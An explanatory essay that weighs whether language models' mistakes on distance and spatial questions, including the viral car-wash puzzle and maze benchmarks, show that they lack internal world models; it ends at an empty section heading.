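# Do language models' failures on distance and spatial questions show that they lack internal world models?

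## The argument from errors to a missing world model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, summarise documents and pass examinations. But they fail some questions that look trivial, including some about how far apart things are or where they lie. Critics conclude from these failures that language models have no internal model of the world, or none they can use, and merely reproduce the ways people write about it. Defenders reply that wrong answers can have many causes, and that a language model may give them despite having a usable internal model of the world.

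A distance question is one whose answer depends on how far apart things are. The answer may be a number (how many kilometres is it from Lyon to Turin?), a comparison (is Turin or Milan nearer to Lyon?) or a choice (is the shop close enough to walk to?).

### How a language model answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts so that the predictions fit a large body of writing. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined Llama-2 models. The largest of these has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

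Programmers don't enter a table of place locations into a language model's parameters. When a model gives the correct distance from Lyon to Turin, the answer alone doesn't show how the model produced it. The training text may have contained the figure, the model may have calculated it from something like the positions of the two cities, or numbers of roughly that size may simply tend to follow questions of that kind.

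Models can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the next prediction, so the model can work in stages and do more computation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Developers now train "reasoning models", of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, to make use of long chains. Many chatbots can also call tools, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter or a map service. A reported failure may therefore come from a model that answered immediately without tools, one that reasoned for several pages, or one that could use a map service, and a failure of the first kind is poor evidence about the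 other two.

### What counts as a world model

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. The same essay calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Most uses of the term involve an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can consult and update, but authors differ on what else a world model requires.

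The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" representation of a set of things within some slice of the world. One of his examples is an ant that keeps a running record of its position as it wanders, and so can walk straight home. Another is a plain database of people and their addresses. At times he asks for more than his definition requires, as when he objects that nobody can point to an explicit data structure, such as a database, inside a language model. That is true, but a network could in principle hold a persistent, updatable representation spread over thousands of numbers, where no engineer could locate it. Marcus has to show that language models lack such a representation, and the absence of an explicit database doesn't show this.

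For Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to start a company called AMI Labs, a world model has to predict. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition: a system that takes the current state of the world and an action one imagines taking, and predicts the state that results. AP quotes a shorter version, in which a world model lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the term in much the same way. In symbols, the system learns a function

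$$s_{t+1} \approx f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ summarises the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. Marcus, in a footnote, sets this definition aside: he doubts that such functions will suffice for general intelligence, and he has in mind something closer to a physics engine, which keeps track of particular objects and their properties.

The difference matters for distance questions. Take a small program that holds a table of city coordinates and the formula for the distance between two points on a sphere. It answers every distance question about the cities in its table. If someone can correct and extend the table, it looks like a world model by Marcus's definition, much as his address database does. By LeCun's it is none, because it predicts nothing about what any action would bring about. A system can therefore lack a world model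 in LeCun's sense and never get a distance wrong. Nor is it settled that language models lack one in his sense: *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 text, holds that predicting the next token across sufficiently varied text may teach a network, implicitly, how actions and events unfold. (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that further training on records of interaction improves such predictions.)

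Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the image collection ImageNet, gives the strictest definition. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she requires a world model to generate consistent worlds, take in images, video and gestures as well as words, and output the next state when it receives an action. A system that handles only text does not meet this definition, however well it answers questions about distance.

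Researchers who study the insides of networks use "world model" in a weaker sense. Gurnee and Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. They called their findings "basic ingredients" of a world model and said these were not a dynamic causal model in their own right. Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turned this weaker sense into a set of tests in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They drop the demand for actions and require only that the network represent the current state of the world in a non-trivial way. A simple function $g$, usually linear, must be able to read a simplified picture of the world off the activations $z$. The same picture must not be as simple to read off the input, because otherwise the network has learned nothing.

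Their definition also supplies what the word "usable" needs. A network may contain a readable picture of the world that the rest of the network ignores. They call a world model causal when some aspect of the output follows from it:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

Here $f_2$ is the part of the network that turns activations into output, and $h$ picks out the aspect of interest. For a distance question, the left side is the distance the model states. On the right side, $g(z)$ gives the model's internal positions and $\varphi_2$ computes the distance between them. If the two sides approximately agree, and still do after someone changes the internal positions, the answer comes from the map.

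A usable world model is one that the system draws on to answer new questions, not just one that an observer can detect. The questions must be new because a lookup table can answer old ones perfectly. Kenneth Li and his co-authors describe a tic-tac-toe program that finds every next position in a stored list of move sequences. The program makes no mistakes, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game.

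### From the error to the conclusion

Marcus draws the inference most broadly, and his main evidence is chess. He reports that language models play openings well because their training text is full of them, but start to make illegal moves by the middle of the game. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent him. He explains these failures by saying that such systems "never induce a proper dynamic world model of the board state", and he extends this explanation from chess to everything else. He allows one possible exception, a network that had learned the board game Othello. Experiments on it were the only solid evidence he had seen that a generative system reliably keeps and uses a full model. His examples come from the first half of 2025, from systems such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so they are dated as a report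 on present abilities, but the inference does not depend on their date.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis drew a narrower conclusion, about geography. Gurnee and Tegmark's map put a number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. In an email that Marcus published in *muddles about models* in October 2023, Davis proposed checking whether a model's stated distances match those misplaced positions, and bet at long odds that they do not. If he is right, the internal map exists but the model does not use it. Marcus added in the same post that models nobody can use downstream "are scarcely worthy of the name", which rules out an unused map by definition.

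Fei-Fei Li wrote that the best models "rarely perform better than chance on estimating distance, orientation, and size", and that they cannot navigate mazes or recognise shortcuts. She was describing multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Judging how far a chair stands from a table in a photograph is a different task from knowing where Turin is, and failure at it may begin in how the model processes the picture. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) gave some support to a gloomy view at the time. It tested leading models on spatial tasks, many of them in both text and image form, and found them near chance on a number of classic tests of animal cognition. Li goes on from such limits to "fundamental limitations when representing or interacting with the physical world", but an error alone does not show whether the problem lies in representing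 the world or in interacting with it.

LeCun makes a broader argument. He told an audience at Brown that language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his evidence is that there are no household robots and no machine matches a house cat. Both he and Fei-Fei Li founded companies to build the alternative, which is a reason to check their premises but not to reject them. HERE Technologies (2026), which supplies map data, makes the same inference. It observes that language models often go wrong on locations, routes and distances, and explains that they are "built to predict text, not to perform spatial calculations".

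Set out in steps, the argument common to most of these passages is short:

1. If the system had a usable model of the space in question, it would answer this question correctly.
2. It answers incorrectly.
3. Therefore it has no usable model of that space.

The argument is valid, because if A implies B and B is false, then A is false. But a valid argument can still reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Suppose someone argues that a neighbour would drive to work if she had a car, and that she takes the bus, so she has no car. She may have a car that is being repaired. In the argument about language models, anyone can check the second premise, that the model answers incorrectly, by reading its answer. The premise in question is therefore the first, that a model with an internal world model would answer correctly.

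That premise is true by definition if a world model counts as usable only when it always yields right answers, but then the conclusion means only that the system got the question wrong, which was already known. For the argument to be informative, its proponents must define "usable" so that a system with a usable world model can still make occasional mistakes, and then show that this mistake was not one of them.

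### What else must go right

A correct answer to a distance question needs at least five things:

1. Reading the question as intended. There is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine, and "how far" may mean by road or in a straight line. The viral question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash turns on noticing that the car has to get there too.
2. Holding the positions, at the precision the question needs.
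3. Retrieving them at the right moment, in the context of this question and no other.
4. Computing the distance or the comparison. Even with perfect coordinates, a number in kilometres takes trigonometry, which few people could do in their heads.
5. Reporting the result in the form the question or the examiner requires.

Only the second item is about whether the system represents the positions at all. The third is close to what "usable" means, because a system can't use a map it can never retrieve. The other three could go wrong even in a system that has a good map and regularly uses it.

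Psychologists describe this gap as the difference between competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failed test always shows missing competence "auxiliary oversight", and they describe three ways in which language models fail for other reasons. The first is an extra demand that the test adds by accident. They report a grammar experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models outright whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often showed better grammar in the same models. A wrong answer to the explicit question was therefore partly a failure to make judgements about sentences on request, which corresponds to the fifth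 item above.

Too little computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model whose users can set how many rounds of internal calculation it performs. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, in which the writer "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The parameters and the question stayed the same, so whatever the model had learned about jars and what fits in them was already there when it got the answer wrong. The first premise of the argument is therefore false for that model and that question.

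The remaining cause is interference. Networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) can form a general method for it and still get new sums wrong, because sums they memorised earlier interfere with the calculation until further training removes them. A memorised phrase about two cities could similarly override what a language model has learned about their positions, though the arithmetic experiments do not show that this happens.

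ChatGPT stated the rule that a queen cannot jump over other pieces, but during the game it moved a queen over a knight. It may have had no record of where the pieces stood, as Marcus believes, or it may have had a record and failed to use it when choosing the move. Either way, it had no *usable* model of the board at that moment, so Marcus can reasonably draw that cautious conclusion. A transcript of moves is not enough to establish his stronger conclusion that no such model ever forms.

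With five steps to choose from, defenders of world models can always blame an error on a step other than the map, and "competence under ideal conditions" can become a claim that no result could contradict. Defenders should therefore suggest which step failed and test whether the error goes away when the model is given the coordinates, allowed more reasoning, or asked for a different answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a model has a capacity. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a chatbot with a delivery route, because a chatbot that has a correct map but fails to use it will still give the wrong directions.

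### How much one failure should count

An argument that fails as proof can still be good evidence. Under Bayes' rule, its strength is the failure rate of systems without a usable model divided by the failure rate of systems with one. Multiplying the prior odds of "no usable model" by this ratio gives the updated odds. The numbers that follow are all invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a system initially seems equally likely to have a usable model or to lack one, and systems without one fail the question 90% of the time. If systems with a model fail it 30% of the time, a single failure raises the probability of "no model" to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If they fail it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The last column of the table gives the probability after three failures, assuming the failures are independent.

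| Failure rate with a usable model | "No model" after one failure | "No model" after three independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 75% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

The higher failure rates in the left-hand column are plausible. If a system represents positions perfectly and gets each of the other four steps right 80% of the time, independently, it will get all four right in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases and fail in the other 59%. At 91% per step, it will still fail about 31% of the time. Failure on a question that strains several steps at once is therefore little evidence about the system's internal map.

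Repeated failures strengthen the critic's case, as the last column shows, but this assumes that the failures are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a model misreads "how far" in the same way in fifty questions, the fifty errors have one cause and are little more evidence than a single error. Fifty errors that persist across different wordings, answer formats and amounts of reasoning would be much stronger evidence.

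The same rule applies to successes. With the 30% figure, one correct answer lowers the probability of "no model" from 50% to 12.5%, a bigger shift than a failure produces, because the example assumes that systems without a model are seldom right. That assumption is poor for a famous pair such as London and Paris. If a system without a map gets the answer right half the time from remembered sentences, a success lowers the probability of "no model" only to about 42%. Obscure pairs are therefore better tests, but the system is also more likely never to have learned their positions, in which case a failure shows only that it doesn't know where those two towns are.

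A network can have a partial world model, though the calculation so far has assumed that it either has a model or doesn't. Kenneth Li and his co-authors define a "local" world model as one that operates only for some part of the world or some kinds of input, and they suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system. They also expect that a network may use a model for part of its work and rough rules of thumb for the rest, as later studies of the Othello network suggested.

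For the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but only 36% for places within New York City. Such a model may have something close to a map of countries but very little of a map of streets. If it cannot say which of two Brooklyn schools is nearer to a given bridge, we cannot infer whether it can place Lyon in relation to Turin. The precision a question needs also matters. A map with errors of 200 kilometres is good enough to tell that Moscow is farther from Lisbon than Madrid is, but useless for estimating the distance from Lyon to Geneva, which is itself less than 200 kilometres.

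## A viral puzzle about a short distance

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted a question he had put to four chatbots. He told them that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while enthusiasts blamed the wording of the question.

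Four screenshots are weak evidence, but a larger test soon followed. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models on behalf of Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many language models. He used no system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually place before a user's question) and had each model choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models chose drive and 42 chose walk. He then asked every model ten more times. Five were right on all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right one to eight times, and 33 were never right.

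Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" when he repeated the test. Fewer models passed, but the average score barely changed. His scores for the repeated runs add up to 106 correct answers out of 530, or 20%, compared with 21% on the single run. The single run was misleading about individual models. Perplexity's Sonar passed it and then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed it and then answered correctly in six of ten.

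For comparison, the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better.

### What the models got right

The wrong answers were much alike. In Opper's *10x run results*, a model that chose walking every time explained that walking such a short distance saves fuel and avoids the hassle of parking. These reasons are true, and walking is the sensible choice for most fifty-metre errands. Jo sorted one Claude model's failures by type and found that about 70% treated the question simply as a matter of distance, and roughly another 20% added justifications such as benefits to the environment.

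In the remaining 10% or so, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and recommended walking anyway. Wunderlich saw the same thing when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then picked walk. Some correct answers also relied on poor reasoning. Sonar chose drive, but argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

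The right answer to the car wash question is "drive" whether the car wash is 50 metres or 5 kilometres away, even though the question appears to be about distance. A model that bases its answer on the distance is therefore reasoning incorrectly, however well it judges distances.

Yubo Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that they could read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

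$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

where $d$ is the distance and a positive score favours walking. They placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, to which one can perfectly well walk. If a model treated the presence of the car as a condition that has to hold, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. In all seven models, though, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop scores, only from a lower starting point:

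$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. In Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, which correspond to odds in favour of walking of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1. Changing the purpose of the trip from coffee to the car wash therefore cut the odds by a factor of more than thirty, but this wasn't enough at short distances, and the model switched to driving only when the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

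The models underweight a precondition of the goal, which is that the car has to be at the destination. The results don't suggest that they have trouble with distance, since their preference for walking weakens as the trip gets longer, as it should.

One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. But it had little preference for walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. In Opper's test, which required a written reply, the same model was right in only one of ten runs.

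A correct answer can therefore come from a general leaning towards driving. To check for this, Yubo Li and colleagues suggest asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now answer "walk". They built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios like this and gave them to ten models. In each pair, changing a word or two (a couch becomes a lamp) removes the hidden requirement. Every model chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of the cases where nothing called for it, compared with 10% for human raters. When the requirement did apply, models did worst where an object had to be at the destination, getting 73% of those cases right and at least 92% of every other kind.

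In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found the same weakness with other vehicles. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and another whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. Eight models averaged 40% on this category, which has only five questions.

### Rewording the question

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away and tested which additions to the question would fix its answer. Jo ran each version 20 times.

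| Added to the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user, including that her car is parked in the driveway | 6 |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these, and further background about the trip | 20 |

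The instruction in the fourth row contains no information about cars, yet it helped far more than telling the model where the car was. Jo argues that it made the model write down the task before reaching a conclusion, and that everything the model wrote afterwards depended partly on that sentence. The transcripts fit this explanation. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

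Jo concludes from the third row that the model had all the information it needed but took a shortcut instead of using it. That isn't quite right, because the added facts give the car's location but not where it has to be. Yubo Li and colleagues stated the requirement itself, for instance by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. All ten of their models then chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the hint's content.

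Models also correct themselves readily. When Jo replied to the wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model changed its answer in 95% of the cases where it had received only the bare question. Jo admits this is a leading question. A neutral "are you sure?" would have been a better test.

Some people got the right answer by warning the model that the question was a brainteaser. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled test of such a warning in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They assembled 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise among distracting numbers, such as a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Sometimes a model detected the problem but complied with the request anyway. The researchers retested those cases on four models, either revealing the trap or asking only the factual question, without the task around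 it. This corrected more than 90% of the failures. A softer hint to consider whether the task was feasible corrected more than 90% in only two of the models.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. This is convincing but unsurprising for the replies they retested, because the model had already identified the problem in them. They did not retest the replies that showed no sign of this, which made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model.

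A warning can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. If there are two options and someone hints that the obvious one is a trap, a model can pick the other without considering the car. Yubo Li and colleagues saw something like this when they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was missing. The model became no better at spotting hidden requirements, but it applied nonexistent ones in about 43% of cases, up from 12%.

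Still, in Jo's experiment, the instruction to name the task cannot have taught Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a car has to be at the car wash. The model must have learned that in training, so for this model and this question, we can rule out that it lacked this knowledge.

The rewording doesn't answer the original complaint, because the model did not use the fact until something led it to, and a user who knows which rewording will help already knows the answer. The fix also doesn't always work in practice. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same ten-line prompt to the next version of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the same instruction inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview coach, it scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then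 correctly explained why the car had to be there. Jo blames lines in the long prompt that call for the conclusion first. This is plausible, but the two prompts differ in so many other ways (the longer one also tells the model to play a job candidate) that the experiment can't isolate the cause.

### Would a world model have supplied the missing fact?

Critics can fairly say that a system that pictured the situation would not have needed the hint. LeCun's definition of a world model, a system that predicts the state resulting from an action, suits this puzzle better than the idea of a map. The owner and the car both start at home, and if the owner walks to the car wash, the car stays at home. A system that predicted this and compared it with the goal would reject walking at any distance. Jo connects the puzzle with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.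 A program has to work out which facts an action leaves unchanged, such as where the car is when the owner walks.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) carries out this reasoning with explicit logical rules. The program works backwards from the goal. Something has to wash the car, anything that washes a car is a car wash, and it must be in the same place as the car. The car is with its owner and not at the car wash, so any acceptable plan has to move it.

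This shows that a system can solve the puzzle if it has a world model with the right rules and always consults it. But people wrote those rules by hand to fit the example closely, and taken literally, they would classify a neighbour with a bucket and sponge as a car wash. A system that gets the puzzle wrong may also still have the relevant knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the same conclusion in 17 of 20 runs once it had to name the task. The critics can defend a narrower claim, that many models do not reliably use what they know about cars and car washes when a question mentions a short distance. That is a serious fault in a model that gives advice, but it isn't evidence about whether the same models can place Lyon in relation to Turin.

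### Whether the question is a trick

The enthusiasts' complaint about the wording has a respectable basis in the philosophy of language. Paul Grice argued that people in conversation assume they are cooperating, which includes giving each other relevant information, neither too much nor too little. If a speaker breaks these norms, the listener has to work out what the speaker meant, according to the summary of Grice's theory in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025). *DRInQ* (2026) adds that wording and intent often differ most in questions.

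Someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that both would do. Nobody with a dirty car in the driveway would seriously ask this about a car wash, so a cooperative listener might suspect that something is unusual. Perhaps the car is already there and the owner is going to collect it. The question never says where the car is, and Opper's forced choice left no room to ask. (Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thinks that chatbots that kept asking such things "would get annoying really quickly".)

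The human results lend this some support. More than a quarter of Rapidata's 10,000 respondents chose walk, though presumably almost all of them know how a car wash works. Some may have clicked carelessly, but carelessness alone could explain the walk answers only if 57% of respondents picked at random. A fair number probably made the same mistake as the models, and nobody would conclude that those people have no model of the world.

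But the models' explanations rarely fit the charitable reading that they assumed the car was already at the car wash. A model that assumed this would have no reason to mention fuel or parking. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to this reading when it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Tang says such questions aren't tricks because any adult answers them without effort, but he has no formal human baseline, and Rapidata's figure is evidence against his claim.

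The pairs built by Yubo Li and colleagues are better evidence, because people checked them first. A scenario was kept only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer, felt confident and found the wording natural enough. The car wash question appears to be among the 15 scenarios that failed this check even after a rewrite, although the published list doesn't record which requirement it missed. So the most famous question of this kind may be a poor test. But models still failed on some scenarios that passed. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models said drive only 46% of the time on average.

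## Test sets that vary the form and difficulty of spatial questions

A puzzle such as the car wash question shows that a model can fail, but not what makes such questions hard or how often the model would fail on others like it. Someone who guesses gets a single yes/no question right half the time, but has only about a 0.3% chance of getting 35 or more right out of 50. A large set of questions can therefore separate ability from luck. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the sampling error in that share is roughly

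$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 86% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of a few points between two models, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

Researchers can also use a program to generate spatial questions, changing one thing at a time. Making the space larger shows where models start to fail. Describing the same space in a different format tests for a world model more directly, because a system that turns every description into the same internal map should answer equally well from any of them, if it can read them all.

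### One maze in two formats

Weijiang Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, ran this test with mazes. They generated 50 mazes of each size from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 cells and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat. They presented each maze both as a drawing made of text characters and as a list of connections. The model had to write the shortest path from the start in one corner to the exit in the opposite corner as a series of coordinates.

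The maze below is smaller than theirs and invented for illustration. In the drawing, # is a wall, a dot is open floor, S is the start and E is the exit.

```
S # . .
. # . #
. . . #
# # . E
```

The list contains every pair of neighbouring open cells. Coordinates give the column, then the row, counting from zero at the top left, so S is at (0,0) and E is at (3,3).

```
(1,2)-(2,2)  (0,0)-(0,1)  (2,3)-(3,3)
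(2,1)-(2,0)  (0,1)-(0,2)  (2,2)-(2,1)
(0,2)-(1,2)  (3,0)-(2,0)  (2,2)-(2,3)
```

The only route from S to E runs through (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,3), and takes six moves. A solver can find it from the list by looking for a pair that contains (0,0), which leads to (0,1), then for another pair that contains (0,1), and so on. The path splits at (2,2), where the branch through (2,1) reaches a dead end at (3,0). This procedure requires no geometry, since it would work the same way if the coordinates were people's names and the connections were friendships.

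A language model receives the drawing as one string of text, row after row, so the cell below S is the fifth symbol. The three symbols between S and that cell are irrelevant to moving down. The model has to work out which symbols are vertical neighbours before it can begin to search.

When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86%, 78% and 80% of mazes in the three smallest sizes when they were given as lists, but only 34%, 28% and 16% when they were given as drawings. (The paper's abstract gives 80–86% for the lists, which leaves out the 78% on 6 × 6 mazes.) The table shows the scores for the smallest and largest mazes.

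| Model and prompt | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, drawing | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 8% | 34% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 32% | 32% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, step by step | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
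| DeepSeek Chat, plain | 14% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| DeepSeek Chat, step by step | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |

Drawings weren't always harder than lists. With the plain prompt, Gemini did better on drawings, and GPT-5 mini's scores in the table are about the same for both formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the 5 × 5 lists from 8% to 86% but didn't change its score on the drawings. One explanation is that written reasoning helps a model follow connections that are already stated, but does little to help it extract them from a drawing.

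A further prompt complicates this explanation. It asked for the path first and the reasoning afterwards, and Gemini still solved 78% of the 5 × 5 lists and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74%. Models write one token after another, so an explanation that follows the path can't have helped to find it. Either the models reasoned first despite the instruction, or their scores with the plain prompt were low for some other reason, such as the way they wrote down the path. (With this prompt, GPT-5 mini did better on the 5 × 5 drawings, at 38%, than on the lists, at 16%.)

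The scoring could also reject valid routes. Weijiang Li and colleagues counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched one stored solution, although their mazes contain loops and can have several valid routes. This rule can't fully explain why GPT-5 mini solved only 30% of the 5 × 5 lists, because Gemini reached 86% under the same rule. But in a separate test, GPT-5 mini correctly answered all 200 true-or-false questions about path lengths in 5 × 5 mazes, so it can evidently work out routes in mazes of this size.

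Larger mazes were harder in both formats, partly because they give a model more chances to make a mistake. If the chance of a mistake per cell stayed the same, a model that solved 86% of mazes with 25 cells would solve 0.86^(81/25), or 61%, of mazes with 81 cells. Gemini solved 42% of the 81-cell mazes from lists. Accumulated mistakes could therefore explain more than half of its decline, but probably not all.

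### Asking twice and combining distances

The 200 questions come from a test of whether a model builds on what it has already worked out. Each prompt contained a maze as a list, followed by four true-or-false questions comparing distances, the last of which repeated the first. Distance here means the number of moves along the shortest path. In the small maze above, S is closer to (2,0) than to (2,2) in a straight line, but (2,0) is more distant in this sense because it takes six moves to reach, while (2,2) takes only four.

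Gemini and GPT-5 mini usually worked out the repeated question again from scratch. Weijiang Li and colleagues conclude that models largely treat spatial questions as independent instead of building up knowledge of the maze. But recalculating doesn't show that a model has no map, because it could use the same map both times, and the maze was in the prompt throughout. Gemini and GPT-5 mini were also the two models that got nearly all the 5 × 5 questions right.

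Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis. At every maze size, its accuracy was the same on the repeated question as on the original, as it would be if the model had copied its earlier answers. But that accuracy averaged about 49%, no better than guessing, so the model was consistent even though it couldn't judge the distances.

DeepSeek Chat scored 50% on the original question in the 5 × 5 mazes and 84% on the repeat, so its answer must have changed in at least 17 of the 50 mazes. The reason may be that the prompt asked for "true" or "false" before the explanation. DeepSeek therefore had to answer the original question before writing out any calculation, but had that calculation in its context when the question was repeated. If so, DeepSeek did use its earlier work.

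Consistency is therefore good evidence of a map only when copying can't explain it. Distances in a maze that one can walk in both directions obey two rules:

$$d(A,B) = d(B,A), \qquad d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$$

A model's stated distances can't all be correct readings of one map if they break these rules. If they follow the rules across many questions, asked in separate conversations and in different words, a shared map becomes a likely explanation. The map might still be wrong, since someone using an outdated street plan can also give consistent directions.

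The other additional test, on combining distances, has a flaw in its design. Each prompt asked three questions about the corners and centre of a maze:

1. Is the top-left corner closer to the centre than to the top-right corner?
2. Is the bottom-right corner closer to the centre than to the bottom-left corner?
3. Is the top-right corner closer to the bottom-left corner than to the centre?

Weijiang Li and colleagues expected the earlier answers to help with question 3, because paths between opposite corners often pass through the centre. The models' scores on question 3 ranged from 2.4 points below to 2.6 points above their average on the other two questions, differences smaller than the sampling error of 3 to 4 points. But question 3 depends on how far the top-right corner is from the bottom-left corner and from the centre, and a model can answer questions 1 and 2 without measuring either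 distance, so the models may have had nothing to reuse.

GPT-5 mini's scores on these questions fell from at least 96% in 5 × 5 mazes to 4% in 9 × 9 mazes. Guessing should get about half of a balanced set of true-or-false questions right, so most of its replies to the largest mazes were probably incomplete or unreadable to the scoring program.

The researchers also say the models' explanations show an understanding that the models fail to use, and they cite "semantic coverage" of 96–99% as evidence. This measures how similar in meaning two of a model's explanations are. Two explanations that make the same mistake can score just as high, so the measure does not show whether the model understood the maze.

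### From stated facts to another viewpoint

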